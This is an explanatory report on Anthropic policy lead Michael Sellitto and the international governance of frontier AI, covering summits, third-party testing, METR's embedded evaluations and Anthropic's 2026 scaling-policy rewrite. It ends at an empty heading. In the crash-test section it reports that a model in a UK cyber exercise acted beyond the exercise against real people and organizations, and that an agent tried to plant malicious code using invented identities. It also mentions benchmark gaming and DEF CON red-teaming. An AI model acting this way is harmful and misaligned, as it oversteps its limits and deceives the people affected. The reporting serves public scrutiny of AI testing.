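# Michael Sellitto on International Coordination of Frontier AI Governance

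## Who is Michael Sellitto, and what part do they play in international AI policy?

Michael Sellitto is a former US government official who represents Anthropic, the company that builds the Claude AI models, in policy discussions outside the United States. They worked on cybersecurity at the White House from 2015 to 2018 and were speaking for Anthropic by August 2023. Their main public position is that a company cannot test its most powerful models well enough on its own, so outsiders have to test them too.

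Most of what Sellitto has said about international AI governance in their own words comes from one panel in May 2024 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. The rest is a few sentences in news stories. Anthropic has published a great deal on the same questions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks about them often, but we can't assume Sellitto shares all their views. Sellitto's job is to explain company policy abroad, and they may agree with all of it or may have argued against parts of it in private.

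### Career before Anthropic

Michael Sellitto is an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its profile, *Michael Sellitto*, is the fullest account of their career. At the State Department, Sellitto was special assistant to Deputy Secretaries of State William J. Burns and Antony Blinken, and advised both on South and Central Asia, and on cyber policy and counterterrorism worldwide.

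In 2015 Sellitto became director for cybersecurity policy on the staff of the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and security policy for the president. They stayed until 2018, serving under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump. According to CNAS, their work included leading talks with other countries on cybersecurity and promoting "a framework for strategic stability in cyberspace" abroad. The framework that the US government favored in those years called on states to accept that existing international law applies in cyberspace and to follow voluntary norms in peacetime, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. States would also set up practical arrangements, such as a known contact in each capital, to keep incidents from escalating.

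This is probably the most relevant item in the biography, because governments adopted the cyber norms without a treaty, much as governments and companies later made promises about AI without one. The comparison is limited, since the cyber norms were for states while some of the AI promises come from companies, and Sellitto is not known to have made it.

After working at the White House, Sellitto became the first employee and founding deputy director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which works on AI research, education and policy. CNAS credits them with helping to build the institute's reputation among policymakers.

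Sellitto probably supplied most of this information. The Milken Institute's *Michael Sellitto*, a speaker page for a September 2026 conference, carries a notice that speakers provide their own biographies and the institute does not verify them. Whole sentences from it also appear in the Paris Peace Forum's *Michael Sellitto* (2024) and in SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023), from a Singapore government conference on AI. The four matching biographies are therefore closer to one source than to four independent ones. There is no particular reason to doubt the positions and dates they list, but the praise is self-description.

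### Changing titles at Anthropic

Sellitto's title has changed at least twice. In August 2023, the POLITICO story *Hackers in Vegas take on AI* (Chatterjee, 2023) called them "head of geopolitics and security policy". That December, SCAI gave almost the same title and said Sellitto examined how AI affects national competitiveness, international relations and international security, which sounds more like analysis than diplomacy. By November 2024 the Paris Peace Forum listed them as Head of Global Affairs, and in September 2026 the Milken Institute listed them as Head of International Policy.

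It is harder to tell how much the job itself changed, because the later biographies give a title but no duties. The newest title also comes from a single page. In November 2026 CNAS still listed Head of Global Affairs, which may only mean that nobody had updated the profile. Reports of a May 2026 meeting in South Korea also differ. Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues* (2026) gives the title as "Global Head of Policy", while MLex's *Anthropic, South Korea explore cooperation on AI safety, cyber risks* (2026) gives "global affairs head". Both reports draw on the same Korean ministry, so the difference is most likely one of translation.

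On August 4, 2026, Anthropic appointed Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, a more senior post than Sellitto's in the same field. Anthropic's announcement put Cuéllar in charge of policy, "strategic international engagement" and relationships with governments worldwide. Cuéllar reports to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to Dastin (2026) in the Reuters story *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, had recently stepped down as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy research institution. Cuéllar had also served since January on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, and left it to take the job.

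Neither the announcement nor the Reuters story mentions Sellitto, and whether Sellitto reports to Cuéllar is not public. The title "Head of International Policy" first appears about a month after the appointment. This timing does not establish that the appointment led to the title, and it is not evidence of a demotion.

Anthropic's general counsel, Jeffrey Bleich, joined Cuéllar in this field that month as "international special envoy", Legal Business reported in *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role*. By the autumn of 2026, several senior people could speak for Anthropic to foreign governments, so readers cannot assume that a statement by "Anthropic" abroad comes from Sellitto.

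Sellitto also sits on the board of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up in 2023 through which leading AI developers work on safety practices. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, it is a nonprofit that does not lobby, and its operating board consists of representatives of the member companies. Sellitto's seat is thus an extension of the job at Anthropic. Sellitto is an interested party when speaking about what AI companies should promise or who should check on them.

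### The AI summits, 2023 to 2026

Sellitto's known time at Anthropic coincides with four government-hosted AI summits. The first two dealt mainly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model well behind the current best can therefore still qualify. The forum says it deliberately chose a broad definition to include more of the organizations that could contribute to its work.

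**Bletchley Park, November 2023.** The UK government under Rishi Sunak hosted the first meeting. Twenty-eight countries, the United States and China among them, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they would work together on the risks. The British committee that vets the jobs ministers take after leaving office later summarized the results in ACOBA's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. It described a series of commitments on international cooperation, safety governance and risk management. (The occasion for the letter was Sunak's own later role as an adviser to Anthropic.)

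Sunak also announced the UK's AI Safety Institute. It was an early example of what are now called AI safety or security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

Governments also pressed companies to publish what is now called a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers a company tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of risk. According to Anthropic's Transparency Hub, where the company tracks its voluntary commitments, it had already published the first version of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. *On the UK Summit*, an essay from shortly after the meeting, counted the published policies as one of the summit's real successes, since "even Meta" had produced one and outsiders could now compare them. It put off judging whether the policies were any good.

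South Korea and the UK jointly hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its best-known result is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies, including Anthropic, pledged to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Ten governments and the European Union also agreed to have their safety institutes work together. Safety was still the main topic, though the governments' declaration now listed innovation and inclusivity alongside it.

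France hosted the third meeting, called the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair. Heads of government and company executives attended, and about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The US and the UK refused to sign (Fortune, 2025).

In the same week, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. In *UK drops 'safety' in AI Security Institute rebrand*, Coulter (2025) wrote that the Labour government had stepped back from regulating AI and that its technology minister said the institute would help "grow the economy". Fortune saw the change as an attempt to fall in line with the Trump administration. Anthropic was also involved in this shift, because the government announced at the same time that the company would help explore how AI could improve public services.

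India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from February 16 to 20, 2026. It was the first summit in the series to be held in the global south and by far the largest. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* puts attendance in the hundreds of thousands, with over 100 countries represented. Seven national leaders came, including those of France and Brazil, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the heads of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. One participant reported almost no Chinese attendees, which may be partly because the Lunar New Year fell on February 17.

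"Safe and Trusted AI" was one of the program's seven themes, according to Diplomatic Courier (2026). The others included economic growth, science, and wider access to AI resources. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* describes an event about how countries could adapt AI to their own needs and industries. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, told NBC that "every country will want to chart their own AI destiny". He announced an AI-focused Peace Corps program and new World Bank funding to help countries buy AI systems.

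Over a little more than two years, the central question moved from how to prevent a catastrophe to how to spread the benefits. Safety stayed on the agenda but became a smaller part of it. That shift matters for someone in Sellitto's job, because a proposal for outside testing was close to the main business at Bletchley but competed with six other themes in New Delhi.

The declarations from these meetings, and the companies' pledges, bind no one in law. A government that signed a declaration can ignore it without breaching a treaty, and a company that drops a summit pledge faces embarrassment, but no fine for breaking the pledge itself. California's SB 53 shows the difference. It requires AI developers with high revenues to report on their safety standards and on incidents, and Dastin gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. (A 2025 study that Cuéllar co-led informed the law,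 and Anthropic endorsed it.)

No known source places Sellitto at the Bletchley Park, Seoul or Paris summits, or credits Sellitto with drafting anything that governments or companies signed there. The clearest link between Sellitto and the summit series is a follow-up meeting in May 2026. Amodei had met South Korea's science minister at the New Delhi summit, and Sellitto attended the follow-up with that minister's deputy. If this one case is typical, Sellitto's part is to continue working discussions that the chief executive has opened.

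### What kinds of evidence there are

The transcript of the VivaTech panel is the only long one, so it is the only source where a reader can follow Sellitto through an argument, with questions and qualifications.

Two short press comments from August 2023 concern DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas where members of the public tried to make AI models from several companies, including Anthropic's, misbehave, a practice called red teaming. "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale," Sellitto told Groll (2023), in *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, a CyberScoop story, adding that even a company with a large evaluation team needs outsiders with varied backgrounds. Sellitto told Chatterjee that governments now took a serious part in hacker conventions that law enforcement had once perhaps frowned on. The first comment is direct evidence that Sellitto favored outside testing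 before the first summit. But it was about a public event with thousands of volunteers, so it doesn't show that Sellitto wanted governments to examine models before release, which is a much bigger demand.

Speaker listings are weaker evidence because they suggest that someone attended, or at least was invited and given a place on the program, but don't show what that person thinks. The Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference separate from the Paris AI summit, listed Sellitto for a round table on November 11, 2024, titled "Trusted AI: First Assessment of Voluntary Corporate Commitments". The topic was a good one to raise with someone from Anthropic six months after the Seoul summit, but the listing doesn't include his remarks.

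Reports of official meetings are similarly limited. Accounts of the May 2026 meeting in South Korea, including one by DigitalToday (2026), follow the ministry's own statement. They name the Korean agencies present, describe what the ministry asked for and quote the vice minister, but not Sellitto.

CNAS lists a piece called "Pacing AI without Washington" on Sellitto's profile with the words "By Michael Sellitto", but this label is not evidence that Sellitto wrote it. CNAS puts the same words on the two stories from Las Vegas, which Chatterjee and Groll wrote and which only quote Sellitto. An article by Sellitto on pacing, which means deliberately moderating how fast frontier AI advances, would be an important addition to the record. However, the title alone is not enough to establish whether Sellitto supports pacing.

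## What does Sellitto say outside testing would achieve?

Sellitto argues that outside testing would make AI regulation workable. They think nobody can yet measure a model's safety well, and that governments cannot regulate effectively without such measurements. They also expect published results to make companies compete on safety.

### The argument at VivaTech

Sellitto states this view most fully in *Operationalizing Responsible GenAI*, VivaTech's video of a panel he shared with executives from Salesforce and Amazon Web Services. The video was uploaded in 2026, but Sellitto mentions the Seoul commitments as news from "yesterday", which dates the panel to May 22, 2024. Malay Mail (2024) confirms that the VivaTech fair took place in Paris that week. The transcript is machine-generated and misspells even "Anthropic", so individual words in the quotations may be wrong.

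The moderator asked how regulation could keep up with such a fast-moving technology. Sellitto first welcomed the Seoul pledges, saying they resembled Anthropic's own policy, and then turned to measurement. Sellitto's premise, stated earlier in the panel, was that "you can't mitigate what you can't measure."

Companies mostly measure their models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. Sellitto said the public ones "are not very good" and are easy to game. A developer can train a model on the test questions or close copies of them, which raises the score without improving the model's general ability. Companies also report their own scores, so a buyer has to trust them.

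Sellitto proposed "an ecosystem of third-party model evaluations", meaning tests by bodies other than the company that built the model. These bodies would test for safety as well as capability and publish the results, in effect as a leaderboard. Companies, including Anthropic, would want to top it, and Sellitto called the result "a safety race to the top". Sellitto thought small companies would gain too, because buyers now go largely by brand and marketing, and independent results would let a startup show that its model is as good as a famous one.

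Nobody on the panel challenged any of this. When the moderator asked for one piece of advice, Sellitto told companies to choose partners who share their values, and cited the three firms on stage as having responsible policies. This advice is rather close to the trust in brands they had just criticized, although buyers in 2024 had little else to base a choice on.

Anthropic had already made much of this argument two months before the panel in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), which also called for independent tests and cited cars, food and medicine as precedents. Anthropic went further there than Sellitto did on stage, calling company self-governance insufficient and saying it expected the law to eventually require some outside testing before a company could deploy a model widely. Sellitto did not say at VivaTech whether the tests should be compulsory.

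### Earlier remarks, from DEF CON

Sellitto had made part of this case, including the worry about measurement, before the first AI summit, around the red-teaming contest at DEF CON in August 2023. In Axios' *Thousands of hackers are throwing the world's cyber arsenal at AI models* (2023), Sellitto said frontier models cost so much to build that knowledge of them was "locked up within a small number of well-funded private companies". At a press briefing that Fortune (2023) covered, Sellitto described understanding the models' capabilities and safety problems as "an open area of scientific inquiry".

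Their comment to Chatterjee about governments at hacker conventions adds little to this, because it only describes who was turning up.

The contest ran into problems that Sellitto's later proposal would have to solve. Groll reported that about 2,200 people attacked models from nine developers. One challenge was to get a model to say that one group of people was less valuable than another. When a participant got a model to say that doctors have more value than other professions, the expert judges could not agree on whether the model had failed. The organizers also hid which model was which, and Groll expected the final report to leave out comparisons between companies. One organizer, Sven Cattell, called the agreements with the developers "more constraining than I'd like". So although the contest was probably the largest public test of its time and Anthropic took part, it was not going to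 produce the kind of ranking that Sellitto asked for nine months later. It is not known which companies insisted on these restrictions.

No remarks by Sellitto have turned up from the Singapore conference in December 2023.

### Does the crash-test comparison hold?

Sellitto's main example was buying a car. A buyer can look up a car's fuel economy and crash-test star rating, and can rely on the rating because third parties run the tests. "There's nothing like this in AI right now," Sellitto said.

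Fuel economy is a weaker example than crash ratings, because carmakers in the United States run most fuel economy tests themselves and the Environmental Protection Agency checks some of the results. For crash ratings, a testing body can buy a car from a dealer and crash it without the maker's permission.

Outsiders can do much the same with an AI model already on sale by paying for access. But the more serious safety tests often need things no customer can buy. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic let government testers examine models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. Anthropic could also refuse, and in September 2026 it reportedly declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model, before release. Kelly (2026) wrote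 in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of such tests. Sellitto's proposal needs some answer to this, but they did not offer one at VivaTech.

They did not say who should write the tests either. In its 2024 policy paper, Anthropic imagined a mixture of private contractors, universities and governments, with government agencies running a few tests for risks such as biological weapons. A fast automated test would come first, followed by a slower examination by experts if that test found signs of trouble. Testers would still have to decide what counts as harm from a general-purpose chatbot, whereas people broadly agree on what counts as an injury in a car crash. At an event that Princeton CITP wrote up, Rumman Chowdhury, who helped organize the DEF CON contest, similarly said that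 AI systems are probabilistic and that it is hard to say exactly what damage they do and how.

BigDATAwire (2024) reported that in July 2024, soon after the panel, Anthropic offered to fund outside organizations that develop new benchmarks, including ones for testing its own Claude models. This may be a reasonable way to get a young field started, but it also gives the testers a reason not to upset their funder. Although carmakers' money raises the same worry in crash testing, that field has other backers, such as governments and insurers, and AI testing would need similar ones.

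The comparison with crash tests is weakest for rare disasters, because a tester can cause a crash but not a catastrophe. Testers instead look for warning signs, or run the model many times and count failures. But if a model behaves well in all of 43 runs, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 7%, assuming the runs are independent and resemble real use. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of runs.) To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about three million clean runs. Even a one-in-a-million rate would mean many failures a day for a model that people use many millions of times a day.

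The UK institute gave Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. Ticong wrote that one agent in the institute's tests tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to get it approved. A human rejected the code.

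That is a failure rate of about 21%. In a separate simulation by Anthropic, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The company warned that the simulation does not predict behavior in the real world. The two tests counted somewhat different things under different conditions, so neither rate is Mythos 5's overall failure rate, and a star rating based on either would mislead a buyer. A fixed test can still compare two models under the same conditions, and on that evidence the newer model was better. This use of testing is more modest than Sellitto's example suggests, but still valuable.

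### Would published scores start a race?

Sellitto's race needs scores that buyers can see and care about. Some now exist. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. It reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

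These rates are shares of the questions that a model could not answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers most questions correctly can therefore have a high rate and still make few mistakes overall. The firm also used slightly different settings, running the OpenAI and Anthropic models at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

Even so, the gap is very large, which shows that publishing a score does not quickly bring the leading models to a similar level. Sellitto could still be right, since some companies will always be ahead of others, and Google may have worked on this problem partly because outsiders were measuring it. To find out whether publishing scores has the effect he expects, one would want each company's scores on the same test over several generations of models, from before and after the results became public, and some sign that customers moved toward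 the better models. The titles of the two posts are about which model is cleverest overall. This fits Sellitto's complaint that benchmarks concentrate on capability, and may be a reason why a bad score on guessing does a company little harm. Guessing is also a question of reliability, and scores on it are almost no evidence about catastrophic risk.

Sellitto has also used "race to the top" to describe companies copying each other's practices, which requires no leaderboard or independent tester. In *Anthropic eyes FedRAMP accreditation in quest to sell more AI to government*, a November 2024 FedScoop interview, the reporter credited the phrase to Amodei and asked whether government policy had helped. Sellitto answered that Anthropic tries new practices and publishes them so that others can learn from them, and gave its safety framework as an example.

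The same interview shows a limit to the leaderboard idea. Anthropic had put its models in a top-secret computing environment so that US nuclear specialists could test whether the models would reveal dangerous information. The company had said it would not share the findings, but Sellitto hoped to tell other developers anything it learned about reducing the risk, which might well make their models safer. Customers would not see a score, though, so they could not reward the safest company. The same is likely true of other tests for the most dangerous abilities.

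I am less convinced by the claim about small firms.

In a 2024 paper, Anthropic proposed testing only the few systems that use the most computing power, to avoid burdening everyone else. Most startups would be spared the cost, but they would have no official score to show buyers unless they volunteered for a test. Anthropic also warned that accurate but difficult tests could favor companies with more resources. The Artificial Analysis figures don't show how testing would affect smaller companies, because all four models come from very large developers.

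### Outside testers inside the companies

By late 2026 some outsiders had much deeper access than Sellitto described at VivaTech. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that Anthropic was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

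An assessment by METR soon showed the limits of outside testing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's best estimate was that the models were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The evaluators wrote in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that they could share their main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster.

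So the public now has to take METR's word for the conclusion instead of Anthropic's, which is better than the situation Sellitto complained about in 2024 but falls well short of published test results. Redactions were less of a problem in an earlier METR pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Apart from exceptions noted in the text, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The difference may be that deeper access exposes testers to more secrets.

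In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that the arrangement is a real check, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

METR has still criticized Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published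 either finding. The objection about authority remains, because METR does this work by Anthropic's choice.

OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

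These reports are useful to specialists and regulators, but a customer choosing between two models would struggle to find the simple, comparable safety rating that Sellitto had in mind.

### Could one test serve several governments?

Sellitto did not say so at VivaTech, but one could infer from their argument that outside testing could also help countries coordinate. Countries disagree about how strictly to regulate AI. If their regulators trusted the same tests, each could still set its own limits, and a company would not have to prove the same facts in every country.

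Anthropic did say something like this in its 2024 paper. It wanted countries to develop shared standards and experiment with mutual recognition, under which one country accepts another's test results. Its co-founder Jack Clark focused more on U.S. interests in written answers that U.S. Congress (2025) published. He said good evaluations would help the United States set technical standards and "lead international discussions".

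Sellitto comes closest to answering this in the FedScoop interview, where the reporter asked whether Europe and the United States might harmonize their rules. He said that Washington first needed a baseline of requirements at home, because without one "it's very hard to engage internationally". He didn't mention shared testing, though his answer is compatible with it.

Events in 2026 showed that a shared test also depends on each government having access to the model. In September the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". By October 11 the administration had reportedly dropped it (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).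 For a few weeks, British testers seem to have needed the US government's approval as well as the companies'.

In a February 2025 statement on the Paris summit, Anthropic asked governments to help measure serious risks, including through third-party evaluators, "for developers building in their countries". That request doesn't extend to developers building elsewhere, so a country that relies mainly on American models would need either early access to them or good reasons to trust American test results.

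## Have companies kept the promises made at the summits?

Companies have partly kept their promises. All 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and ten had done so by that December. Some companies, including Anthropic, have weakened the more important promise, which was to stop work on a model that is too dangerous.

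At VivaTech in May 2024, Sellitto said the Seoul commitments asked 16 companies for something very similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Sellitto had also supplied a quotation for the UK government's press release announcing the commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. In it, Sellitto called them "an important step forward" and pointed to Anthropic's existing policies, red teaming and work with outside experts. In both statements, Sellitto presented the pledges as other companies adopting what Anthropic already did, though a prepared quotation is weak evidence of what someone privately thinks.

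### How similar were the two texts?

The comparison was fair. The table sets the Seoul text, from AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), beside Anthropic's RSP at the time.

| | Seoul commitments | Anthropic's RSP in May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Test for dangerous abilities at least every three months |
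| Thresholds | Each company sets the point at which a risk becomes intolerable | Anthropic defined the next danger level in detail and left later ones mostly blank |
| Mitigations | Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards | Specific safeguards for each defined level |
| Publication | Publish a framework by the Paris summit | Public since September 2023 |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the thresholds | Pause if the safeguards for the next level are not ready |

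Under both, a company looks for dangerous abilities, decides in advance how much risk is too much, prepares safeguards, and holds back if they aren't good enough.

The Seoul signatories kept more freedom, though. Their commitments use the phrase "as appropriate" four times, including in the lines on outside evaluations and on consulting governments about thresholds. Each company picks its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so one company could release a model that another would have stopped, and both would have kept the promise. Companies can also focus on different risks. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the risks listed for the Canadian company Cohere include malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, while Anthropic's list starts with weapons of mass destruction.

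The Seoul pledge was stricter than Anthropic's policy in one respect, because it made no exception for what competitors do. Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first RSP had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe. Five months after Seoul, Anthropic widened the exception so that the company could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

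### Who has published a framework?

Four more companies joined after Seoul, bringing the number of signatories to 20. In December 2025, METR counted 12 that had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also left two others out of the 12: IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

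Ten of the 12 frameworks came from the original 16 companies. The other two came from Magic and Nvidia, which joined later. No later full count is known. In its July 2026 *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) to publish full frameworks.

Some published frameworks leave out at least part of the main Seoul pledge, which was to stop developing or deploying a model under certain conditions. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By this measure, fewer than a third of the signatories had turned the whole pledge on stopping into company policy.

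Companies may not keep even those policies. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. It did not grade G42 or Microsoft. The institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers ranked Anthropic first overall, with a C+.

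The wording of the frameworks is also loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. These are demanding standards for a young field, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But a company that matched the best of its peers on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the subject doesn't fully explain the low scores.

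### The earlier White House promises

Researchers have also scored companies on an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 16 companies. Nine of them also signed the Seoul commitments, which the paper does not assess.

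They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if documents it had released by the end of 2024 showed that the answer was yes. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, so it had less than six months to release such documents.

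Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. They averaged 17%, and 11 scored zero. These scores don't prove that their security was poor, because companies have good reasons not to describe their defenses in public, and some of the signatories hardly develop models of their own. The Seoul signatories also promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights, and outsiders have the same trouble checking whether they have.

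The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, where Sellitto is on the board. The forum may encourage good practice, or large, closely watched companies may tend both to join forums and to publish more.

Wang and colleagues criticized the White House for creating no way to monitor the promises. The Seoul text is a little better because companies agreed to publish something outsiders could read, but the text gave nobody the job of checking it.

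### What the later meetings did

The Paris Peace Forum held a 90-minute round table on voluntary commitments in November 2024 and listed Sellitto for it. No record of what anyone said there has turned up.

Sellitto would have had a recent case to discuss. Four weeks earlier, Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the RSP and admitted some lapses, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its log of changes to the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but Anthropic made it after missing its own deadline.

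Anthropic called the February 2025 Paris summit a "missed opportunity". It welcomed the companies' safety plans and wrote that governments "need to enforce the transparency of these plans". So by then Anthropic thought voluntary publication was not enough. But enforcing transparency only makes companies publish their plans, and a company could still publish a weak plan or change a strong one.

At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, AI developers made a new set of promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, reports in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* that the companies promised to share anonymized information about how people use AI and to improve testing across languages and local settings. Better testing could help people whose languages the models handle badly. But the commitments include no danger thresholds and no promise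 to stop, and IAPS called them a retreat from Seoul.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

On February 24, 2026, within days of the New Delhi summit, Anthropic replaced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which it had presented as a public promise not to "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains that sentence. In it, the company separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally.

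Even if other companies don't do the same, Anthropic will keep its protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. It will also publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make that argument, it will wait until it can too. Both promises apply only to a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or whose arrival coincides with a rough doubling in the pace of AI progress. Otherwise, Anthropic says only that it "would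 strongly consider" a pause.

Neither promise covers a close race in which some companies are careless. Anthropic wrote that such a race has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. Its main reason for the rewrite is that a careful company that stopped in such a race would let the least careful companies set the pace and would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models.

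Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. US politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and a single company probably couldn't achieve the strongest protection for model weights. Testing had also been less conclusive than Anthropic had hoped, an example of the measurement problem Sellitto raised at VivaTech. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are released before the results are in.

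Critics say that Anthropic loosened its central pledge, and this is hard to deny. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as saying that its biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause. People disagree more about what the old pledge was worth. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was open for business. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who had read an early draft, told TIME that Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models.

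Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favorable. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But they worry that rivals will copy the weaker pledge without copying the new risk reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

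Their point about honesty is a good one. But people outside the company had treated the pledge as firm, and Anthropic had let them.

### Does the Seoul pledge still mean anything?

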